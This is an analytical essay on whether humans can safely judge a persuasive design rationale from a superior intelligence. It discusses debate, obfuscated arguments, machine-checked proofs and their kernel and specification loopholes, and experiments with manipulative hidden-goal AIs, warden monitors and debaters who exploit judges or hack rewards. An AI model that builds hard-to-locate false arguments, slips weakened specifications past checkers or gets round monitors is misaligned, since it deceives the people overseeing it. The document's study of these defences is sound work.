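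Alexander thinks most people are right to distrust persuasive arguments most of the time, because otherwise any smooth talker could convince them of anything. He had heard that terrorists are disproportionately well educated and that many are engineers, and he suggests that clever people who have never been taken in by an argument above their level have had no reason to learn distrust. This is speculation, but it bears on a committee of engineers, since success at ordinary engineering problems is unlikely to teach anyone how to handle a rationale from a superior mind.

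If hostile senders are clumsy, readers who build whenever they are convinced gain 360 units over the thousand messages, which readers who always refuse give up. If hostile senders are skilful, the readers who build lose 8,550. Refusing is therefore the better policy unless the reader is about 96% sure that hostile senders are clumsy. These figures assume that going without the plant does no harm. If it meant a loss of 5 units, from blackouts for example, building would be the better choice at any risk below 6%, so a sender who wants the plant built has every reason to describe the blackouts at length.

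Another drawback Alexander mentions is that only people who never learn this helplessness can find out that something everyone takes for granted is wrong, though they are also more likely to end up as homeopaths or worse. Medicine deals with the problem by dividing the work. Most doctors ignore exciting new studies, while institutions sift through them and tell the doctors what to believe.

Yudkowsky warns against the opposite abuse, dismissing any argument you dislike because a biased person selected it. If boxes with diamonds are more likely to have a blue stamp, the stamp is evidence of a diamond no matter who points it out. He thinks the danger of being misled is greatest when you are hearing about a subject for the first time and from only one side. Readers of an alien rationale are largely in that position, and they have no other experts on alien power plants to trust instead. Alexander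 refuses to be persuaded only in notoriously deceptive fields that he knows little about, and trusts his reasoning elsewhere. Physicists could similarly accept the rationale's calculations of output, which they can redo, and stay at their original 10% on its claims about the groundwater.

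## Can careful checking expose a false explanation?

Readers who can't rely on how convincing a rationale sounds may still be able to question it. Questioning helps only if a true claim is easier to defend against a careful checker than a false one, even when the arguer is far cleverer than the checker. Computer scientists have studied this since the 1980s, and their early results are surprisingly encouraging.

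### Questioning an all-powerful prover

In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the *interactive proof*. A prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier with limited power that a claim is true by answering the verifier's questions, which are chosen partly at random. The procedure must be *complete*, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, and *sound*, meaning that no prover, however clever, can get a false claim accepted except with small probability.

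Suppose the verifier is colour-blind and holds two balls that look identical to her. The prover claims that one is red and the other green. The verifier puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again, and asks whether she swapped them. A prover who sees two colours can always tell whether she swapped them. If the balls are the same colour, the prover can only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. Intelligence doesn't help with guessing, because the answer depends on a coin toss the prover didn't see.

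The same idea works for much harder claims. By 1990, computer scientists had proved that interactive proofs exist for every problem a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take longer than the age of the universe. One such problem is working out which player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size.

The sender of a fixed message can't take part in such an exchange, because nobody can write down answers to questions that depend on coins the verifier hasn't tossed yet. The message therefore has to contain the full proof, but readers can still check it with random tests. Suppose a rationale includes a table *C* of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns and claims that it is the product of two other tables, *A* and *B*. Redoing the multiplication in the ordinary way takes about a billion steps, but readers can pick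 a random column *r* of zeros and ones and compare *A*(*Br*) with *Cr* in a few million. If *C* is wrong anywhere, the comparison fails at least half the time, so 20 comparisons almost certainly expose the error. Computer scientists also know how to rewrite a proof so that any error spreads through the text and readers can find it by checking a few random places, but the sender has to supply the entire proof in that format.

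Ordinary arguments don't spread their errors like this. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of a conference organiser who checks a schedule for clashes by picking requirements at random. If the schedule breaks one of 200 requirements, the organiser has to check 190 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

People also make mistakes when they check. Zhang and colleagues prove that a human verifier can still limit the chance of accepting a false claim, whatever the prover does, if she can bound how often each check would let a false claim through. But every extra check adds another chance of rejecting a true claim by mistake. If she carries out each check correctly 98% of the time, a true claim passes all 50 checks only 36% of the time.

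In their procedure, the answer to a clarifying question doesn't count as evidence, however reassuring it is. This rule is harsh for readers of a rationale for a power plant, because they probably have no way to test its groundwater claims that has a known chance of exposing a false one.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Another way to check a long argument is to set a second arguer against it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that two AIs argue in front of a human judge. In later versions, when one debater attacks a step in the other's argument, they argue about that step, and keep narrowing the dispute until it is small enough for the judge to check without following the whole argument. A debate about groundwater might end with whether a certain mineral dissolves in weak acid, which a laboratory can test in an afternoon. In theory this works for a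 huge class of problems, but the theory assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, so that an honest one could always find the flaw.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported from experiments with human debaters and judges that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem. Both debaters may know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows where the argument fails.

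Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers set as a challenge. A quick test shows that it is not prime, so it must have smaller factors. A dishonest debater denies this by claiming that it has no prime factor below some number *X* and none above *X*. At least one of these claims must be wrong. If an honest debater could reliably say which one for any *X*, she could keep narrowing the range until she found a factor, but factoring such a number is enormously hard. She can therefore say only that there is a mistake somewhere. The dishonest debater can also claim, without locating it, that there is a mistake in the proof that her test works.

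Barnes and Christiano admit that a judge could probably tell these two arguments apart, since one looks much harder to verify than the other. But for every physics question they had been studying, they could apparently construct a false argument that looked like an honest one. Doing so doesn't require superhuman intelligence. A debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, asserts it, and repeats. A debater with the wrong answer soon has a stock of plausible false claims to build on.

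Suppose a safety case for the power plant has 10,000 steps, all of which must hold, and exactly one is wrong. A committee that checks 100 steps at random has a 1% chance of finding the error. If the committee initially thought there was a 10% chance that the case was false, finding no error lowers this only to 9.9%. To have a 95% chance of finding the error, it would have to check 9,500 steps. Random checking works much better if a false case must contain many errors. If 5% of the steps in any false case were wrong, 100 random checks would find at least one error 99.4% of the time.

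An honest opponent is supposed to do better than random checks by going straight to the weak point. In an obfuscated argument, she doesn't know where that point is, so she does hardly better than random checks would. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if debaters have limited computing power, people can trust only conclusions that the debaters' own resources are enough to verify. In the technical version of this claim, debate can then prove no more than a single written message could prove to a checker who uses randomness. That removes much of the advantage a live arguer seemed to have over a fixed text.

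They also point out that experts are often justified in being 90% sure of something without being able to write an argument a layperson could verify. Similarly, an honest sender might know from long experience that the plant is safe but have no explanation short enough for humans to check.

### A debate that doesn't depend on finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the honest side can win without locating the mistake. A prover, Alice, breaks her claim into subclaims. An estimator, Bob, only has to give each subclaim a probability of being true. Alice then picks one of his probabilities and says it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach a question a human can judge.

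If Alice's argument is obfuscated, Bob can assign low probabilities across her subclaims. Alice must then show that a particular probability is wrong, which she can't reliably do if she doesn't know where the flaw is either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always produce probabilities that Alice can't distinguish from the true ones, using not much more computing power than she does. An honest Bob therefore wins on average against a dishonest Alice.

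But an honest Alice can also lose. Suppose that all 10,000 steps of her safety case hold and that Bob gives each a probability of 99.99%. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them hold is only 37%. Alice would have to convince the judge that 99.99% is too low for some step, and few human judgements are that precise. She can win only with an argument that is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't overturn the conclusion. A case built on many separate tests might be stable, since no single test would matter much. Some true claims may have only unstable arguments, and the procedure rejects those claims. For a power plant, rejecting a true safety claim would usually do less harm than accepting a false one.

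The first version of the paper itself had a mistake in its main theorem, caused by how it defined stability. Three other researchers found and fixed the mistake, and are now co-authors.

Besides stability, the guarantee requires that the claim break down into questions people can judge correctly, and that Bob have computing power comparable to Alice's. A company can meet the second condition for its own AI by training one copy to estimate and another to prove. The recipients of an alien message have no estimator as capable as the sender, and no prover who will answer when they challenge a step.

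### Debate against a single adviser

Researchers have tested simpler debates, usually by comparing them with *consultancy*. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge can often ask questions. Someone reading a rationale alone is in a similar position but can't ask questions.

Experiments with debate in 2024 had mixed results. Khan and colleagues gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't see. Debate helped weaker judges find the right answer, and making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy. Kenton and colleagues also tested debate on tasks where the debaters had no hidden text, including mathematics and coding, and found that it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. This is probably because debate works partly by bringing out hidden evidence, as each side quotes the passages that hurt the other.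 With a received design, only the sender has the hidden evidence, so no opponent can quote it.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people and many more with AI judges. The questions covered ten scientific and technical developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life. Each question had one true and one false answer. Claude Opus 4.5 played either both debaters or a single adviser, and judges chose an answer before and after reading the arguments.

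| Judge | Format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Single adviser | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Debate improved people's accuracy and a single adviser didn't, which is some evidence that truth has an advantage when people hear both sides. The advantage is small, though. Guessing would give 50%, and with roughly a hundred people per condition, the gap between 57.6% and 48.8% could be due to chance. Votes weighted by confidence did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. People who were at least 85% confident after the arguments were right 75% of the time, but only about a quarter of the judgements were that confident.

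AI judges did not reliably benefit, which is a problem for anyone hoping to use a trusted but weaker AI to assess a stronger one's rationale. Discussion among judges could also make things worse. In panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies, outnumbered judges were more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one. Panels that mixed different models showed the opposite pattern.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) may explain why some judges benefit from debate and others don't. In its version of debate, one AI proposes a solution to a programming problem or a grid puzzle, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker AI that can see the whole problem judges whether the solution is right. In three of five combinations of models, adding the critic raised the judge's score, which weights performance on right and wrong answers equally, by 7 to 16 points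 compared with hearing only the proposer. Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong answers. In the other two combinations, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge relied on it too much, checking the solution much less often once it had the critic's opinion.

A single critique worked as well as a full debate with replies. This helps recipients of a fixed message, because they could have an AI criticise the rationale without needing the sender to reply. But the AI has to understand the design better than they do, and they have to check its criticisms.

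Debate may also help in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that debate training makes models less likely to score well by exploiting the judge instead of doing the task. However, Carro and colleagues cite another experiment in which debaters learned to exploit the judge.

None of these experiments involved an arguer vastly more capable than everyone checking it. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison of four kinds of oversight, in which debate did best but every kind succeeded less often as the supervised AI grew stronger.

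### Proofs that a machine checks

Readers can check a mathematical claim without having to outwit its author. In the programming language Lean, an author writes a proof in such detail that a small program called the *kernel* can check every step, not just a sample, so obfuscation can't hide a flaw. Style, reputation and the number of arguments have no effect on the result.

In November 2026 a startup called Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum computers, that it had found with an unreleased Anthropic model. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Scott Aaronson wrote that he hadn't yet understood the proof but believed it because it came with a Lean certificate and human experts had gone through it and understood it. Four of those experts had already written an exposition, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis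 Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026). According to Aaronson's *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, two human mathematicians retracted an earlier proof from 2019, which had no Lean certificate, after a colleague found an apparently fatal flaw in one lemma.

When a theorem has a certificate, whether readers should believe it no longer depends on whether its author can persuade them, even if the explanation is terrible. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the paper feels like the work of "someone who's on psychedelics". Apparently nobody had understood it yet, but Aaronson was fairly sure it was right because it had a Lean certificate.

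Machine checking also finds mistakes in arguments that experts have long accepted. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and its proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company directed dozens of AI agents to rewrite the proof in Lean in 24 days. Most of the problems they found were minor, such as misprints and missing assumptions, but 34 were more noteworthy. The most substantial involved a key step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook's *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) concludes that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true, and *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, explains how they proved it by another route. These flaws were honest mistakes by mathematicians who wanted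 colleagues to follow their arguments, and a hostile author would presumably hide a flaw better.

A fixed message could carry such a proof. The sender wouldn't know Lean, but could describe a few rules of logic, and readers could write their own checker. The finished classification has 43.1 million lines. At 40 characters a line and the 100 bits a second that Turchin imagined, sending it would take over four years, which is slow but not absurd. Some arguments may be too long to write out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that the version of a computation humans can judge may be far longer than the version an AI can follow, so researchers want debates that explore only part of the longer version.

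The checker can have faults of its own. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the proof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. It also got past a week-old version of an independent checker, which had an unrelated bug. Lean's developers fixed the kernel bug an hour after receiving a report of it. By October, Lean came with four additional kernels, as *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes. One of them, con-leche, has a machine-checked proof that it accepts no contradictions, assuming that standard set theory has none. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), by the creator of con-leche, reports that mathematicians used this kernel to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis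 when it appeared in November. A superior intelligence might still find a bug that humans had missed, but it would have to get a false proof past several independent programs.

Checking a proof can also mean running the sender's code, because Lean files may contain programs that run while Lean processes them. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, describes isolating Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem from the rest of the computer before compiling it, because AI-generated code could in theory delete files. Readers who refuse to run the sender's code would need the proof as plain data that they can feed into their own checker.

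### What exactly did the machine check?

A kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it can't check that the statement means what people think it means. Xena gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, so the statement as written is false when *a*, *b* and *c* are all 0. That slip is harmless, because nobody could prove the result. A slip that makes a statement weaker is more dangerous, because the proof succeeds and readers believe it establishes something stronger.

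Of the 290 or so OpenAI results that came with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 in which the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main result, but a hurried reader could easily assume it did. Mismatches can also be hidden in definitions. The statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of them, and in November 2026 the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully.

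The written argument may also differ from the one the machine checked. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, doesn't correspond to the proof in OpenAI's paper. Such a mismatch doesn't undermine the theorem that Lean checked, but anyone who trusts the written proof because of the Lean proof is relying on an argument that Lean didn't check. A sender could exploit this by attaching a valid proof to an explanation that misdescribes it.

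For the power plant, the formal statement would be a *specification*, an exact list of what the plant must and must not do. Suppose the sender proves that a single plant, in rock of a stated type, will never raise any of twelve named substances in the groundwater by more than 0.1% of the safe limit within eighty years. Even if every step is valid, the proof covers only a mathematical model of one plant, so real plants could still cause harm. If governments build 2,000 of them over the same aquifer, together they could raise a substance by up to twice the safe limit. The harm could also come from a thirteenth substance, begin in year ninety, or result from cracks in the rock under a real site that the model left out.

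An expert could spot some of these gaps, and a specification of a few pages is much easier to study than a rationale of several thousand. But someone has to decide whether those twelve substances are the right ones and whether eighty years is long enough, and the rationale will probably include a chapter of arguments for both choices. If readers base their idea of safety on that chapter, even a flawless certificate will show only that the plant meets the sender's standard.

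## What can recipients do besides refusing to read?

Recipients who have a proof that a power plant meets its specification still have to decide whether the specification is good, and the rationale can influence that decision too. They can limit this influence in several ways, most of which don't require them to be as clever as the sender.

| Option | What it blocks | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
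| Destroy or ignore the message | All harm from the message | Everything useful in it | None needed, but hard to enforce |
| Study the design without the rationale | Persuasion | Nobody knows what the parts are for | No direct tests |
| Use the rationale only as a source of hypotheses | False claims that a test can expose | Years of work | Ordinary engineering practice |
| Set the standard before reading | Arguments for a lower standard | The standard may not suit the design | Indirect and mixed |
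| Spread the decision over people and time | Individual mistakes and passing enthusiasm | Delay, and more people who could leak the plans | A mathematical model and follow-up surveys |
| Have another AI comment | Pressure and visible inconsistencies | Some good designs rejected | Two experiments with 270 people |
| Warn or train the readers | Part of the effect of persuasion | Good arguments may lose force too | Several experiments without long follow-ups |

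### Destroying the message or keeping it secret

Hippke and Learned think people might contain or destroy a message that arrived only once and in one place. People can't contain one that repeats, especially if amateurs can receive it. Destroying an AI's design achieves even less, because anyone with a similar model can ask it for another design.

Turchin wanted to restrict access to a message, as well as forbid people to follow its instructions or run its programs. Only the discoverers and a small group of trustees would know where the signal came from, and nobody would store its content on a computer connected to the internet. If the message proved dangerous, an international agreement would forbid anyone to download it again, and a satellite would jam the signal. Turchin proposed such strict measures because a private dish one to three metres wide might be enough to receive a strong signal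 once its position and frequency are public.

Turchin thought the best protection would be to postpone SETI until humanity had its own superintelligent AI, which could screen messages as antivirus software screens files. Alexander Panov told him that this wouldn't work, and that a single international programme would have a better chance of enforcing strict rules. Turchin admitted that our AI might lose to an alien one with a head start of millions of years. Even if it didn't, people would have to decide whether to believe their own AI's explanation of why an alien design was safe.

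*Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program* (Wright, Haramia and Swiney, 2022) argues instead for openness, in response to a proposal to guard SETI facilities much like nuclear power plants in case governments fought over a signal. It argues that no country could keep a signal to itself for long. Telescopes that search for signals are expensive because they have to look everywhere at many frequencies, but a receiver for one known signal might cost between tens of thousands and a few million dollars. Heavy security could also convince other countries that there was something worth fighting over, and so cause the conflict it was meant to prevent. The paper recommends sharing the data, as the current post-detection principles do, and teaching policymakers what a signal could and couldn't offer.

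Sharing the data is a good answer to the fear of rivalry, but it doesn't address persuasion, because it also gives everyone the rationale. The better policy probably depends on the design. Publishing the plans is reckless if one laboratory could make a dangerous molecule from them, but publishing plans for ten thousand power plants would let many more people criticize them while adding few who could build them. Wright and colleagues give the international fusion project ITER as an example of how rivals could share such a project. Its members, including the United States and China, have equal rights to the intellectual property it produces.

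### Using the rationale without relying on it

Engineers can't do much with the plans alone, but they don't all have to read the whole rationale. One team could read it and pass on each testable claim in its own words, leaving out the case for building. A second team would then make the decision after seeing only the plans and those claims. This would remove the sender's ordering and wording, which the JANUS experiment found models slant more than their choice of facts. It wouldn't restore anything the sender had left out, and what the first team read might influence which claims it passed on.

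The second team can treat each claim as a hypothesis. If its members can derive the plant's output from physics they already know, they don't need to trust the sender about it. They can test other claims, and they should choose the tests themselves.

Tests are much worse at detecting harms that are rare, slow or dependent on particular conditions. Suppose ten plants run for five years without a leak. If the chance of a leak is the same every year, we can be 95% confident only that it is below about 6% per plant per year. At 6%, ten thousand plants would have 600 leaks a year. If the leaks come from a seal that takes thirty years to corrode, a five-year trial would not detect them. It would also miss a harm that requires a certain type of rock, or a thousand plants above the same aquifer.

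Engineers often speed up ageing with heat, pressure or vibration, but they have to know which process to speed up. If the machine is unfamiliar, they may have learned this from the rationale.

### Setting the standard before reading

A committee can decide what would count as safe before it reads the sender's arguments. It could list the harms to investigate, the length of the trials, the number of plants to allow at each stage and the results that would end the project. Damage to groundwater would almost certainly be among the harms, because planners have dealt with it for decades. Before showing an AI any of the message, the committee could also ask it how past power plants have harmed people.

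No experiment has tested alternatives to refusing to read on a decision to build something. The closest evidence concerns *cognitive forcing*, which makes people pause, or commit to their own answer before they see an AI's. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research and reports that cognitive forcing reduces overreliance in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations do. But three versions of it did not reduce the biasing effect of AI recommendations when 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

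A standard is also easy to change. The rationale might include an argument, perhaps a correct one, that a limit designed for coal plants makes no sense for this one. A committee could let members who have read the rationale tighten the standard, but require the consent of people who haven't read it to loosen the standard. This would sometimes block a good design, since the people with the veto would know least about it.

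### More people and more time

Adding decision-makers can make a mistake more or less likely, depending on who can act alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers several people who all want what is best for everyone, any of whom can start a project. Each estimates the project's value with some random error, so adding people makes it more likely that someone starts a bad project. Turchin's argument about the least cautious reader uses the same reasoning.

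In their model, the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the project's true value is −1, each person has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it worthwhile. The table applies the model to five people under three rules.

| Who must approve | Chance that a bad project (−1) goes ahead | Chance that a good project (+1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 58% | 99.99% |
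| A majority | 3% | 97% |
| All five | 0.01% | 42% |

The top row describes publishing the plans, which any holder of a copy can do. Building thousands of plants is closer to the other rows. When any one person can act, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people share their reasoning, or act only if the project would still look good assuming everyone else had judged it more harshly. They admit that sharing information can itself be the dangerous act, and that applies here because a holder who circulates the rationale to get advice increases the number of people who might be convinced and act alone.

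The majority's 3% chance of approving the bad project also depends on members making mistakes independently, whereas a persuasive text pushes all its readers in the same direction. If the rationale raises everyone's estimate by 1, each member's chance of approving the project rises to 50%, and so does the majority's. A committee therefore protects much less against persuasion than against ordinary error, unless some members have not read the rationale.

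Waiting should help, because persuasion fades. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month (2025), and that only about a seventh of AI's effect remained after five to ten months (2026). A committee could wait a year after its last reading and then vote based on the test results and its own notes. But the participants in those studies had little reason to think about the subject again. Members who had spent the year defending the plant in public might remain just as persuaded.

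### Another AI as adviser

Readers could have a second AI point out manipulation as they read. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 120 people, who each discussed four decisions with an AI. They picked one of two job candidates, one of two business strategies and one of three investment funds, and decided which files a coding assistant could open. In two of the four conversations, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to hire the weaker candidate. Some participants also had a *warden*, an AI that read the conversation and sent them private notes but could not block anything.

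The AI with the hidden goal succeeded 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The reductions were 45 percentage points for investments, 39 for file access, 38 for business strategy and 19 for hiring, though the reduction for hiring was not statistically significant. In one investment conversation, the warden noticed that the AI was playing down expected value and told the participant to stick to their calculations.

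Wardens also raised false alarms. They lowered the success rate of honest AIs by 8.6 points, partly by treating an ordinary discussion of a candidate's strengths and weaknesses as an attempt to steer the decision. In the file conversations, the false alarms did less harm because participants usually offered to share a few files instead of the whole folder.

The warden in this experiment was an older and weaker model than the one it was watching. The researchers examined the effect of this capability gap in simulations where language models also played the people making decisions. The AI with the hidden goal succeeded in 34.7% of conversations without a warden, 13.5% with a warden no more capable than the model it was protecting, and 10.8% with a warden as capable as the manipulator. Letting the warden explain its concerns had a larger effect than making it more capable. In a separate comparison,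 the manipulator's success rate was 23 percentage points lower when the warden could explain its concerns than when it could send only a fixed alert.

An adviser's value for power plants depends on whether it stops a larger share of bad designs than of good ones. After statistical adjustment, the simulated decision-makers made the right choice with an honest AI 93% of the time without a warden and 82% with one. They gave in to a manipulative AI 32% of the time without a warden and 7% with one. If readers of the thousand messages behaved the same way, a warden would cut harmful plants from 32 to 7 and safe ones from 837 to 741. The risk per plant built would fall from 3.7% to 1.0%, almost exactly the break-even point.

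But these wardens had an easier job than an adviser on an alien design would have. The scenario included the fund odds and candidate profiles, so a weak model could check the manipulator's claims against them. The wardens also had instructions to look for signs such as false urgency, guilt, impersonated authority and suspicious claims. A calm chapter on waste that never mentions groundwater shows none of these, except perhaps to someone who already suspects the omission. The manipulator's general instructions didn't mention a warden, whereas a superior author would expect readers to use AI advisers and could write to convince those too. A weaker adviser can therefore help readers notice pressure and contradictions, but there is little reason to expect it to find a flaw that is beyond both it and its users.

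Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested a similar adviser, an animated dog that stayed on the screen and could alert users when an AI flattered them, favoured a brand or otherwise manipulated them. Among 150 participants, live alerts reduced the share of manipulative recommendations that people followed from 71.7% to 53.7%. Alerts that also required a written response seemed less effective (63.0%), though the difference could be due to chance. Briefing people beforehand did not significantly help. Across all groups, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative reply, so the alerts seem to have changed what people did without making them better at spotting manipulation.

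### Warning and training the readers

Telling people that they are talking to an AI does not by itself make them harder to persuade. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points with no label and 13.1 with a prominent AI label. The label made little difference, probably because almost everyone already knew the chatbot was an AI. When participants also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its goal, support rose by only 6.3 points.

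The general warning that Orchinik and Rand tested had a similar proportional effect without revealing the chatbot's instructions, and it left people's overall trust in AI almost unchanged. Such a warning is useful for an alien rationale because nobody can look up what the sender intended. If the sender stated its aims, readers would have no more reason to believe that statement than the rest of the message. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr make the same point about companies, whose disclosures can mislead unless someone audits them.

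Training also has some effect. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), some of the 274 American participants spent about 15 minutes playing the part of a language model in training by predicting words, imitating answers and picking the responses that people would prefer. Their odds of then doing what an AI urged them to do were 42% lower than those of participants who had watched a video on the history of AI. The effect was barely statistically significant, and no real money was involved. The training also seemed to make people less likely to give to charity, as well as less likely to pay a swindler.

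*Inoculation* is an older method in which people see weakened examples of manipulation so that they can resist the real thing. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) proposes using it against AI, and cites a 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains in which the protection extended to arguments that the training hadn't covered. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a larger meta-analysis, of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, in which inoculation made people better at judging information without making them distrust everything. They also cite five studies in which people learned to recognise emotional manipulation but got no better at telling true from false unless they were also reminded to think about accuracy.

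This difference matters because if a warning leads readers to be convinced by half as many hostile rationales and half as many honest ones, the risk per plant built stays the same.

Engineers could get more relevant practice from designs with hidden flaws. Suppose an AI writes convincing rationales for a hundred flawed machines and a hundred sound ones, and the engineers decide which to build. They would learn which omissions they tend to miss and get a rough estimate of how often a hostile sender could convince them. In the earlier example, building stopped being worthwhile when that rate passed about 9%, so a team that accepted 20 of the flawed machines would know not to build anything based on a text alone. Accepting only two would be less conclusive, because the real sender might be far more persuasive than the practice AI.

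None of these studies of AI persuasion measured whether the protection lasted. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that people may get used to disclosures, and a committee would have to stay alert for years.

### What refusal costs

Refusing every design is safe only if we can safely do without them. In the example of a thousand messages, refusing them all gives up 900 units of benefit but avoids 9,900 units of harm, so it is much better than building every design. Turchin's case for accepting a message applies when refusing is worse. If we are likely to die out anyway, an alien program with a 50% chance of killing us could still improve our odds.

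The same reasoning works for smaller dangers. If going without the plant means losing *c* units, building is the better choice when the risk of harm is below (1 + *c*)%. At the original risk of 10%, the loss from blackouts would have to be more than nine times the plant's benefit. Few countries could honestly claim this, because they can also build solar farms and nuclear reactors. A country should estimate *c* from its own records before it reads what the sender says about blackouts.

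A hostile sender may also want recipients to do nothing. Turchin imagines a message that warns us not to experiment with a certain particle because the planet would explode. The warning might save us, or it might be a trick to keep us from developing a technology. A rule against building what a message describes doesn't protect against a message that tells people not to experiment.

Governments can also build the plants slowly. Suppose they share one plant on a site far from any aquifer, and let the number double every ten years as long as nothing goes wrong. When the first plant has run for eighty years, there will be 256 plants instead of ten thousand, so a slow leak would be discovered while the damage was still fairly small. Building slowly would not reveal a harm that appears only when thousands of plants are running. Reaching ten thousand would also take about 133 years, and each new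 generation of officials could read the rationale's arguments for going faster.
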